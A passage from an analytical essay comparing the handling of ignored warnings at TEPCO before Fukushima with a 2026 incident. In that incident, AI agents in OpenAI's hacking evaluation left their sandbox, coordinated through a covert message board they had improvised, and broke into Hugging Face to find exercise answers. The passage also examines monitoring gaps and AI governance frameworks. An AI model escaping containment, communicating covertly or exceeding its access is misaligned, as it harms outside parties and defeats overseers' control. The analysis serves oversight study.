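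This reasoning leaves out every response between a shutdown and a study. A rough calculation shows how much that matters. The two Fukushima plants, which TEPCO would have had to close together, generated electricity equal to about 23 per cent of demand in its area. If that was about 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year, replacing it would have cost 400 to 700 billion yen a year at the fuel prices in the judgment. We can compare that with the expected loss from a flood, using the 13.3 trillion yen award as the cost of an accident.

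| Basis for the estimate | Yearly chance of a tsunami reaching 10 metres | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|
| TEPCO Design, 2004 | Just under 1 in 100,000 | 0.13 billion yen |
| TEPCO Design, delivered just after the accident | Just under 1 in 10,000 | 1.3 billion yen |
| 2002 assessment, if every such earthquake flooded the site | About 1 in 500 | 27 billion yen |

Even the highest expected loss is less than a tenth of the cost of a shutdown. On money alone, the High Court was right that the estimate did not justify closing the plant. But 27 billion yen a year, or even 1.3 billion, could have paid for a lot of sealing and waterproofing. The award also understates the harm, since it leaves out the deaths and the loss of people's homes and communities as such.

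The High Court also counted the inaction of the regulator and other companies against the shareholders. That inaction is reasonable evidence of what informed people thought, but weaker evidence that they were right, because they relied on the same engineering society for their method.

The Supreme Court instead decided the cases against the state on avoidability, meaning whether the missing precaution would have prevented the accident. In June 2022 it ruled on four suits by evacuees and overturned findings against the state in three of them, according to CNIC's *News Watch*, the bulletin of an anti-nuclear group. The majority reasoned that the regulator would probably have ordered a sea wall designed for the 2008 estimate. The real earthquake was far larger, and its tsunami came over the eastern sea front, where the estimate had put the water below ground level, so the wall might not have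 stopped it. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that waterproofing the buildings could have prevented the accident.

The 2008 figure looks prophetic partly because the 2011 flood also reached about 15 metres, but the estimated event and the real one were less alike than their heights suggest.

Lower courts have followed the Supreme Court on the state's liability. The Tokyo High Court did so in January 2024, in a case summarised in the Japanese Ministry of Justice's *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*. A court in Osaka did the same in September 2026, according to Adnkronos' *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more suits by evacuees, as *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* reports. TEPCO still has to pay compensation, and Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports another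 order against it in October 2026. Such orders do not settle whether the tsunami was foreseeable, because Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for damage even if it was not at fault.

### Doors, generators and the other plants

TEPCO could have partly protected the plant while the study ran. The shareholders argued that it could have made the buildings watertight in about two years, or put an emergency power source on higher ground, a proposal that the Taipei Times (2025) mentions. The High Court answered that nobody would have relied on watertight doors alone before 2011. The accepted approach was to keep the whole site dry with walls and breakwaters, with sealing or raised equipment only as a supplement.

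Judges and critics who know that the plant flooded can easily overrate such ideas, as mock jurors did when they judged a city's precautions after a river flood. The fairest way to test the ideas is to look at what engineers were proposing or building before March 2011.

Japan Atomic Power, which runs the Tokai No. 2 plant south of Fukushima, offers the closest comparison. In August 2008 its executives agreed to look into defences based on the 2002 assessment. The company was already planning an embankment made from soil left over from other work. Calculations using the 1896 fault gave a tsunami of 12.2 metres, which would get past the embankment, so between December 2008 and September 2009 the company added waterproof doors, shutters and low barriers to the buildings. When its staff heard of TEPCO's plan to wait for a study, some asked whether it was right to put the matter off, though the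 company accepted the plan for its report to the regulator.

The High Court discounted this work because the sealing was inadequate and the company was not motivated by a belief that a disaster was close. The inadequate sealing is a fair reason to doubt that similar doors would have saved Fukushima Daiichi, where the estimate put the water more than five metres deep. But the company's motive helps the shareholders' case, because it shows that a company could spend money on protection against a tsunami it thought unlikely, without shutting its reactor.

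The other plants are less useful for comparison. Hamaoka, on the coast south-west of Tokyo, had reactor building doors that were waterproof to about waist height. The plans for them were approved between 1978 and 1997, but the doors' original purpose is unclear. Onagawa, north of Fukushima, stood on higher ground, and its owner supported TEPCO's approach to the assessment.

TEPCO's papers are better evidence that the idea of partial protection predates the accident. The slides for the February 2008 meeting proposed waterproof pump motors and better seals on doors and other openings, but these were for a tsunami of 7.7 metres. In August 2008, after Muto's decision, the engineers wrote that the company should carry out feasible measures without waiting for the revised method.

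The proposal to move the generators has less support. Some of the plant's emergency generators survived the flood but could not supply power because the switchgear they needed was under water. An engineer in 2008 would have had to think of moving or sealing both the generators and the switchgear. The right combination is easy to specify now, so anyone who claims that TEPCO should have chosen it needs to show that an engineer would have done so in 2008.

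### How American law treats directors

In *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, Yoichiro Hamabe asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are extremely unlikely but extremely damaging. American courts usually avoid ruling on whether directors judged such a risk correctly. The leading cases come from Delaware, where most large American companies are registered.

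Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors who made a decision were properly informed, acted in good faith and honestly believed that it served the company. Shareholders who cannot rebut this presumption lose, however badly the decision turned out. One reason for the rule is hindsight. In *Joy v. North* (1982), a federal appeals court observed that lawsuits are a poor way to evaluate business decisions, because judges cannot easily reconstruct the circumstances years later. Delaware also lets companies exempt directors from damages for mere carelessness, and most large companies do.

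This rule would probably have protected Muto's decision, because he had listened to a long presentation, asked questions and sent the problem to specialists. A Japanese court has since taken a similar view in a case where shareholders tried to stop the restart of reactors at another plant, Shika. The judge said directors would not normally breach their duty if they acted after experts had examined safety, according to Japan Today's *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors*.

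The rule protects decisions, so it gives less cover to directors who never considered a danger. The Delaware court addressed that gap in *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. It said that directors must try in good faith to ensure that a system exists to tell them whether the company is obeying the law. *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) established that directors can breach this duty by failing to set up any reporting system, or by setting one up and then knowingly ignoring it. Both require bad faith, so for years such claims nearly always failed.

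*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) strengthened the duty. Blue Bell Creameries made only ice cream, and in 2015 listeria in its products killed three people. A shareholder obtained the board's records, which showed no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the minutes contained no sign that the directors had heard of them. The company replied that it had followed food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. Delaware's Supreme Court thought this insufficient for a danger it called "mission critical", and allowed the case to go ahead. The court was deciding whether the shareholder had a case to argue, so it assumed that his allegations were true.

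This test is less vulnerable to hindsight than the Japanese one because the shareholder did not have to show that the directors could have foreseen the outbreak, and the court could check the board's arrangements using documents written before anyone fell ill. Hindsight can still affect which risk a court regards as central, although food safety is clearly central for an ice-cream company, as reactor safety is for a nuclear operator.

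The test gives shareholders little protection, however. A board can satisfy it with a committee that meets regularly but hears little of value. BP's board had a committee that received safety reports before Texas City. TEPCO's executives met regularly about earthquake safety, and one meeting included a slide on tsunamis, so an American court would probably have found that a system existed. To win on the second ground, the shareholders would have had to prove that the executives knowingly ignored a warning, which is difficult when the company has ordered a study of it.

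The TEPCO shareholders argued that the directors had failed to build a proper system for managing risk. The High Court rejected the claim because the shareholders had not specified what the system should have been. It added that without a foreseeable tsunami, any such failure had nothing to do with the accident. The reasoning in *Marchand* is the reverse, since a working system is what allows directors to foresee a danger.

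### The four questions

The 2002 assessment was one of a series. The Headquarters graded its confidence in 18 possible earthquakes and gave five of them a C for location, so the C for this one was not unusual. The tsunami height calculated for Fukushima Daiichi was more unusual. It was nearly three times what the plant was supposed to withstand, and it astonished people who worked with such figures. Nobody seems to have counted how often other calculations produced similar results that later proved exaggerated.

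The 2008 estimate showed that a tsunami higher than the plant's ground level was possible and that TEPCO had no defence against one. Its probability was very uncertain, and respected specialists disagreed about it. The estimate was therefore weak evidence for closing a plant, but enough to justify looking for inexpensive protection.

The study cost little compared with any building work. Its main drawback was that the plant stayed unprotected while the study lasted. Searching for tsunami deposits, as the academic had advised, would have been another modest check, like photographing Columbia's wing. TEPCO could have sealed doors while running either check.

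The warning stopped with Muto, who had the authority to act but chose to wait for an answer from the body that wrote the existing method. He did not set a level of evidence at which interim work would begin. TEPCO also did not promptly give the new figure to the regulator, which learned of it on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. Justice Koichi Kusano agreed with the acquittals in 2025, but suggested in a separate opinion that the lawyers might have had a case if they had treated the failure to report as the crime. A prompt report would have required almost no engineering work from TEPCO, and the regulator could then have decided whether three years was too long to wait.

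## OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion: the alerts and e-mails of 2026

TEPCO's executives had almost three years between the tsunami estimate and the flood, but OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had less than seven weeks between its staff first noticing an AI agent breaking the limits of its environment and agents breaking into another company's systems. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own by taking actions on a computer. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its newest models could hack, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Without being told to, agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, to look for the answers to the exercises.

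The evidence about the warnings is thinner than in the earlier cases and comes almost entirely from OpenAI's own reports and from employees who spoke to the New York Times. More may come out, because the attorneys general of 15 states have asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, according to WIRED.

### What staff noticed at the time

In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI describes four occasions on which staff or monitoring tools picked something up.

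| Date | What somebody noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some disallowed internet access | The report mentions no action |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged activity on the research network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 and 5 July | An internal service failed, and responders found signs of an administrator-level break-in | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
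| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping ExploitGym about five and a half hours later |

The agents had invented the message board themselves. OpenAI wanted most of them to work separately, but they had found they could leave notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software, the same service that failed on 4 July.

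OpenAI's agents reached the internet again on 8 July, the day after testing resumed, and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI learned that its own agents were responsible, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

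OpenAI's technical report ends with a chronology of 18 things the agents did before the July outage. Both this chronology and the 16-entry timeline in the company's blog summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), leave out the observation in late May and the alert of 27 June. They record what the agents did, most of which investigators pieced together afterwards, but a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI watched the danger grow for months. On 26 May, for example, agents in an unrelated piece of work wrote to Hugging Face accounts that were not theirs. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the events of July, although it now looks like a rehearsal for them, and nothing in the company's report suggests that anyone saw it happen.

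### Why on-call staff let the test run

OpenAI does not explain why its on-call staff thought on 27 June that the test could continue. One likely reason is that ExploitGym asks models to find and exploit weaknesses in software, so a tool that looks for signs of hacking will raise alerts even if every agent stays within bounds. Staff who traced an alert to ExploitGym may have thought that this explained it. Also, 27 June and 4 July were Saturdays and 19 July was a Sunday, so a small weekend team may have seen each problem first. OpenAI does not say whether that mattered.

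The argument against the decision is that the responders had found more than hacking. According to the technical report, they linked the activity to agents using the internal service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. OpenAI had set up the environment to prevent such behavior, so the standard existed before the accident, as it did for the pressure test on the Deepwater Horizon.

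This argument depends on what the responders understood. "Improvised message board" may be a description that OpenAI's investigators supplied in August, when they knew what the board had been for. Responders in June may have written only that a test was putting odd files in a shared service. Dekker made the same complaint about the investigators of the Cali crash. The incident record from 27 June would show how the responders described the files, but OpenAI has not published it. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who follows AI safety closely, objects that the report contains no reasoning by OpenAI's employees.

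OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, wrote on X in August that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point". He added that the working theory that day was very different from what the company knows now, and that the need for improvement was "obvious with the benefits of hindsight". WIRED points out that some employees clearly did know about the board, and that OpenAI has not explained why the news did not reach Stuckey.

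His remark about hindsight is fair for someone who had only the evidence of 5 July, but not for the organisation, which had found the board at least once and probably twice by then. The June alert and the July incident were eight days apart and involved the same internal service.

The missing information could have changed the response. On 5 and 6 July OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the agents had used, withdrew their shared credentials and told the service's developer about the flaw. Those were sensible steps for a security hole, but agents that had been cooperating to get round the limits of their environment were likely to look for another, and they found one within about two days of the rebuild. NASA had likewise repaired tiles after a foam strike without fixing the foam. OpenAI's leaders might still have resumed testing if they had known about the board, because nobody had yet seen agents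 use one to attack an outside company.

### "Could" or "should"

OpenAI published a technical report and a blog summary on the same day. The report says that with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary repeats the sentence almost word for word, but uses "should" instead of "could".

Saying that a signal "could" have triggered a response admits very little, since almost any signal could have if someone had read it differently. "Should" means that somebody fell short of a standard, and the reader is entitled to ask what the standard was. Adding "with the benefit of hindsight" to "should" makes the sentence confusing. Staff did nothing wrong by missing what the signals meant if they needed to know the outcome to see it, and hindsight is irrelevant if they didn't.

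The observation in late May should have reached the top. The team saw internet access that OpenAI had disallowed, so nobody needed to foresee an attack on Hugging Face to know that a control had failed. In its blog summary, OpenAI states that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident. The technical report has no such sentence, and OpenAI has not explained the difference.

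Press accounts, by contrast, have overstated the admission. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* credits OpenAI with a claim about prevention, when the company spoke only of an earlier response. The article also says that the company "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the internet. One internal team knew this, and an inquiry would have to decide whether that team's knowledge counts as the company's.

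### The employees' e-mails

A second set of warnings came to light on 29 September 2026, when the New York Times published *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman. Months before the intrusion, two employees had told top executives, in e-mails the reporters had seen, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

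The full article, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted, adds that staff had raised similar concerns for months and had also asked about weaknesses in the kind of software OpenAI used to manage everyday safety. Two employees said the company dismissed such questions or acted on them too slowly. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, answered that the company takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising safety issues, but recognises "a need to move faster". The article discloses that the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

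The executives answered these e-mails and gave a reason for carrying on, so "ignored" is not quite the right word. They made a decision, and people can judge it as one. By contrast, the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July lacked a fact that others in the company had.

The e-mails were also more general than the alert of 27 June. As far as the article shows, they did not mention ExploitGym, the message board or any particular model, so an executive could not have learned from one that agents were communicating with one another. In that respect they resemble the general threat reports of summer 2001.

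But the employees did specify what was missing. OpenAI already used chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flags signs of trouble. The monitoring covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but OpenAI's blog summary confirms that it did not run on the evaluations in this incident. An executive could have checked for this gap by asking for a list of what the monitors covered. The employees' warning was precise enough to act on, like the warnings about worn equipment at Texas City.

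The executives wanted to protect the schedule for models heading for release, but a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release drove most of the intrusion. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part. Nobody has shown that the e-mails were about the tests that went wrong, and the e-mails' full text and exact dates have not been published.

### Would the present monitor have caught it?

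OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, had it been running, would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but OpenAI was testing the system on a case whose answer it already knew. In its account of the investigation, the company says that it improved the monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) for the types of behaviour seen in the incident "using the hindsight of our investigation". If the deployed system includes those improvements, its success here shows that the tuning worked, but not how well the system would catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

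The claim also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a monitor reads a million attempts at tasks, 100 of which contain something dangerous, and catches 95 of the 100. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the harmless attempts, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms, and fewer than one flag in ten will be real. At one in 100,000, it will raise about ten false alarms, and nine flags in ten will be real. The monitor's performance on the July incident is the same at either rate. OpenAI has not published its monitors' false-alarm rate, although it has run them over millions of past attempts.

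OpenAI's claim that the safeguards on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe has the same problem. Those safeguards screen for dangerous hacking, and ExploitGym consists of hacking exercises, so they would presumably have flagged well-behaved agents too. That is why OpenAI had switched them off for the test.

Paging responders earlier might not have prevented the breach. On 19 July they began stopping the test within six hours of the alert, and if they had reacted the same way to an alert a day before the breach, they would have had plenty of time. But when they received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, they investigated it and let the test continue.

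### Were the signs plain?

Some critics think no clever monitor was necessary. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune published a commentary by Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, under a headline that called the hack "just a matter of time". Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, treats the e-mails as proof in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026). He calls for OpenAI's management to go and predicts that the Times's headline will be the first exhibit in any lawsuit.

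The e-mails prove that executives had heard about weak monitoring, but not that they had heard about agents escaping. The phrase "just a matter of time" may reflect only the sense of inevitability that comes with hindsight. A critic can answer this objection by citing documents written before the intrusion. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, Mowshowitz lists previous escapes from test environments and says that some of the warnings appear in the safety document OpenAI issued for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such documents are better evidence than anyone's later sense of having seen it coming, though they also describe many other problems.

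His other complaint, that OpenAI was slow to notice an attack already under way from its own computers, does not depend on foresight. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and no alert at OpenAI led anyone to investigate until 19 July. He quotes the journalist Harry Booth, who wrote that models under evaluation run on a separate system that is not monitored by default.

Hugging Face did notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that software sorts "real signals from the daily noise" and that the intrusion came to light because several signals fitted together. Its task was easier than OpenAI's because any stranger taking over its servers was bad news, while OpenAI's staff had to tell permitted hacking from forbidden hacking by the same agents in the same week. Still, OpenAI's staff had several signals about one service, and nobody put them together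 before the attack.

Jake Williams, a security researcher interviewed by WIRED, asked why OpenAI was not monitoring its tests if it had signs that agents were attacking the service. This criticism is strong from 5 July onwards. By then the response team had found an unauthorised administrator account and other traces of a takeover, and it knew enough about the route to withdraw the credentials that the test agents shared. Two days later, OpenAI restarted its cyber tests without chain-of-thought monitoring. That decision looks poor even without knowing what happened afterwards.

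### What the outside investigators studied

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident. They published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the activity against Hugging Face, according to Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*.

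Some of the findings rest on small samples. The investigators followed the work of 30 agents closely and found that nine had received assignments that could be traced to a single coordinating agent. If those 30 were a random sample, the share among all the agents could be between about 15 and 50 per cent.

The investigation's scope is a more important limit for judging the warnings. OpenAI describes it as an assessment of how the models behaved, and it was not an inquiry into which employees saw the alerts or why they made the choices they did. The security firm CrowdStrike checked some of OpenAI's other findings, but as an adviser to the company's lawyers. Employees' statements to reporters are therefore the only independent account of who knew what that can be compared with OpenAI's.

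### The new escalation rules

OpenAI's plan has two main parts. The first is a set of severity triggers, which name the kinds of behaviour that staff must escalate and the response each requires. Its examples are attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and getting past another company's security. These closely match the events of May to July, so they too come from a known case. But Hopkins recommended this kind of list after the Longford explosion. OpenAI was still developing the triggers when it published its report. In the second part, it promised to specify which teams must take part in a response, and who may stop a test or approve restarting it.

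The second part is a deadline. When the chain-of-thought monitor finds something concerning, OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. It pages people at any hour for the most severe alerts. If the safety, security and research teams cannot prove the flag false within 30 minutes of the page, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. WIRED's account merges the two 30-minute periods, which together could take up to an hour. OpenAI is also building a way to shut tests down automatically if nobody answers.

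This reverses the burden of proof that the engineers faced before Challenger's launch, because uncertainty now leads to a pause.

The 30-minute rule might not have changed the outcome on 27 June. That day's alert was not false, because something was moving around the network. Responders traced it to its source and judged that it did not require a halt. If "false positive" means that nothing happened, the new rule would have stopped the test. If it also covers real activity that staff consider a normal part of the test, they could have closed the alert within minutes and carried on. The alert also came from a cybersecurity tool, whereas OpenAI describes the rule in connection with its chain-of-thought monitor. Alerts from other tools, and things that employees notice, fall under the escalation triggers OpenAI had yet to finish.

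How well the rule works also depends on which alerts count as severe. If many harmless tests trigger pages, researchers will lose time to each pause, and managers with a release date will want to raise the threshold. OpenAI has not said how often it expects the rule to apply.

The new rules had a first test in September, when OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. A review of earlier activity also found other unauthorised access that had gone undetected. The article that DT Next reprinted does not say when those other cases occurred, so they may predate the new monitoring. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, then announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, its newest model, because its researchers had raised security concerns. Staff warnings evidently reached people who could stop a release, and this time the company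 put them ahead of its schedule. Nobody outside the company can yet say whether it did so because of the new rules or the embarrassment of July.

### The four questions

OpenAI does not appear to have published how many other alerts its monitoring tools raised between May and July, how many of those came from hacking tests and meant nothing, or how many concerns employees sent to executives. Without these figures, nobody can say how much the alert of 27 June stood out. Indirect evidence suggests that agents often misbehaved in small ways. The company says cheating on tasks is common and usually involves finding answers on public websites or in old versions of code. The team that saw an agent on the internet in late May may therefore have assumed it was another case of cheating. An administrator-level takeover of an internal service was presumably much rarer.

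The evidence of a containment failure became stronger each time, though none of it pointed to Hugging Face. In May it showed that an agent had reached the internet against the rules and was exchanging messages. By late June it showed activity spreading through the network, and by 5 July it showed that someone or something had taken control of a service.

The easiest check for the leaders of the response on 5 July was to ask around and look up earlier alerts about the same service, including the one from 27 June, eight days before. Keeping the tests closed for longer would have been harder, but OpenAI had already stopped them for about two days. It could also have looked at the exercises. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its makers had said that some might be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of those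 the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other. Nobody could have known that figure in advance, but OpenAI could still have listed the unsolved tasks and set them aside while there were doubts about containment.

The warnings reached different levels of the company. The observation in May seems to have stayed with the team that made it, and the June alert went no further than on-call staff. OpenAI says that such behaviour did not fit neatly into its existing categories of safety or security incident, and it started writing rules for escalating it only afterwards. The employees' concern about monitoring went straight to executives, who had the authority to extend the monitors to the tests but put the release date first. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Stuckey made many of the day-to-day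 decisions about security, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not closely involved.

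## What reaches the boards of AI developers now

The OpenAI executives who received the employees' e-mails answer to a board of directors, which can overrule their decisions if it knows about them. The company's safety framework, its published policy for finding and controlling catastrophic risks, largely determines what directors hear. Most developers' frameworks call for a report up the hierarchy when a model is nearly ready for release. They give much less detail about what should happen when a monitor or an employee notices something odd at another time.

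### OpenAI: a committee with the right to ask

In May 2024, OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee of its board, which OpenAI (2025) describes as overseeing major model releases. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the steps below the committee. Staff test a new model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. If the model could pose severe risks, they also write a Safeguards Report on the planned precautions. Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. The panel can request more tests or outside opinions before it makes a recommendation. The chief executive then decides, and he can do so without the panel.

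The board's committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, reverse a decision or order a different one. But the rules on decision-making do not name any report the committee receives regularly, so its directors, like BP's, have to know what to ask for.

Directors who do ask have some legal backing. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points to agreements that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when OpenAI restructured. These require directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security.

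The panel reviews each release that the framework covers, but the research prototype behind most of the July intrusion was never considered for release. The framework has a fast track for dangers that develop suddenly, though somebody has to recognise the danger and request the fast track.

Incidents follow a separate route. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May to meet Californian and European rules, refers to an internal response plan. Monitoring software, employees, users, regulators or journalists may report a problem. Staff then judge its severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". The public description does not mention directors at that stage, although the internal plan may. By contrast, OpenAI does promise to show its Safety and Security Committee, and the board of its Irish subsidiary, any material change to the framework itself.

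The same document casts some doubt on OpenAI's claim that its agents' behaviour did not fit its existing categories of incident. The framework was published at about the time staff first saw an agent using the message board, and it already listed "evading the controls of a model developer" under loss of control, one of its four categories of risk. However, its example of severe harm was a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Agents leaving notes in a software service matched the category but fell far below that scale, so a responder might reasonably have been unsure how to classify the behaviour.

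OpenAI has been changing these arrangements. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company disclosed six more incidents and began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Such a rule would require a report months before a release review. OpenAI says it is working towards this.

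### Anthropic: reports without a committee

Anthropic's directors receive more without having to ask, at least under the version of its policy examined in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Staff send reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who oversees the policy. Those two decide what to do, and the reports then go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Before a release, the trust also receives comments from internal and external reviewers. This makes it harder for doubts to be lost before they reach the top, as they were between the vaccine advisers and President Ford in 1976.

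The policy ties the tests behind these reports to fixed intervals and to increases in the computing power used for training, so the timing of the tests does not depend on whether anyone is worried. But the reports are summaries, and directors receive them after the two executives have made their decision.

Staff can also report a breach of the policy anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and a complaint about that officer goes to one or more directors. Anthropic promises to protect people who report breaches, and not to use contracts that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

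Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026, so some details may have changed. The new version dropped the company's promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports, which outsiders can check against what later happens. Directors who read these reports still see the risks as the company's staff have chosen to describe them.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

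The other large developers had promised their directors much less when Stelling and colleagues read their frameworks. Google DeepMind referred to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" without identifying them. Meta mentioned a leadership team that takes part in decisions. Neither framework gave employees much of a way to raise a concern without going through their manager.

xAI had no structured reporting to senior managers or the board, but it promised to protect employees who reported breaches, including to government agencies if there was an imminent threat to the public. It also said that it might survey staff about where AI was heading. An xAI employee with one alarming fact therefore had a protected way to report it, while the directors had no assurance of a regular report in which to look for it.

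These companies may tell their boards more than they publish. Google and Meta are large listed companies with long-established boards, and a short public framework is poor evidence of what those boards discuss.

### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues, who work mainly at SaferAI, a group that rates how AI companies handle risk, graded 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Each score runs from 0 for no mention to 100 for an exemplary rule. One researcher first scored the governance criteria, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

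Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and the median was 18. On governance the median was 20, but a company that copied the best rule from each of its rivals would have scored 75, so developers could improve their governance a good deal by adopting rules that already exist.

One criterion covers how companies report risk to senior management and the board. The table lists the scores the team discusses and the recipients it cites as evidence.

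| Company | Score | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 75 per cent | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and the trust |
| OpenAI | 75 per cent | Safety Advisory Group |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | 50 per cent | A committee of managers and an executive committee |
| Amazon | 50 per cent | Two senior executives and the company's lawyers |
| Naver (South Korea) | 10 per cent | Hardly specified |
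| xAI and Cohere | 0 per cent | Nobody specified |

Only Anthropic's evidence includes directors. Because the criterion counts senior management and the board together, a company can score 75 per cent without promising its directors any information. A separate criterion covers whether the board has a risk committee. OpenAI and Naver scored 90 per cent on it, Anthropic scored 25, and the other nine companies scored 10 or less. Anthropic therefore had routine reports but no dedicated committee to read them, while OpenAI's strong committee had no routine report.

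The grades measure what companies have written down. The team acknowledges that a company may do more than it publishes or less than it promises. For example, xAI released its model Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document, although it had committed to sharing test results. The team also did not assess the quality of the promised procedures. Its benchmark comes from an earlier paper by one of its own members, and SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The team discloses both facts and has published its reasons for every score, so readers can check the scores.

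OpenAI's score for reporting was among the highest, yet about half a year later its alert stopped with on-call staff. The score covered reports on what a model can do and how the company will contain it, but not whether someone on call at a weekend would phone a director.

A safety drill would test what people do when they receive an alert. NVIDIA scored 75 per cent on escalation for promising regular drills. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gave drills a lower priority than continuous red-teaming, in which people attack a safeguard to see whether it holds. Red-teaming can show that a monitor raises an alert, but not how the person who receives it will respond.

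### What the law makes developers report

Most of the new laws require developers to tell the public or a regulator, rather than their own directors, about risks. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describe the duties below.

| Rule | Main duties | Timing |
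|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a plan for catastrophic risks, report on risks from internal use, report critical incidents | Risk reports every three months or on another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar plan and reports on internal use | Similar schedule for risk reports |
| EU code of practice | Give the European AI Office a description of how a model is used and secured, report serious incidents | Incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
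| Illinois's SB 315 | Publish a plan, hire an outside auditor | Audit every year |

The California and New York laws require companies to describe their precautions and follow them, but set no minimum standard for them. California can fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. The EU code binds only developers that have signed it, though others must still show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI has made the directors of its Irish subsidiary responsible for overseeing these risks for EU purposes.

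The Illinois audit covers compliance with the law, so an auditor could find that a company had fully followed its plan even if the plan sent alerts to the wrong people. Anthropic's earlier policy limited its outside reviews in the same way, to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

One provision of SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, and to share those disclosures with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Developers don't have to share a disclosure with an officer or director accused in it. This is the clearest legal route by which a specific warning can reach directors without an executive's approval. It also creates a record that directors received the warning, which would help shareholders who had to prove under *Caremark* that a board knowingly ignored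 it.

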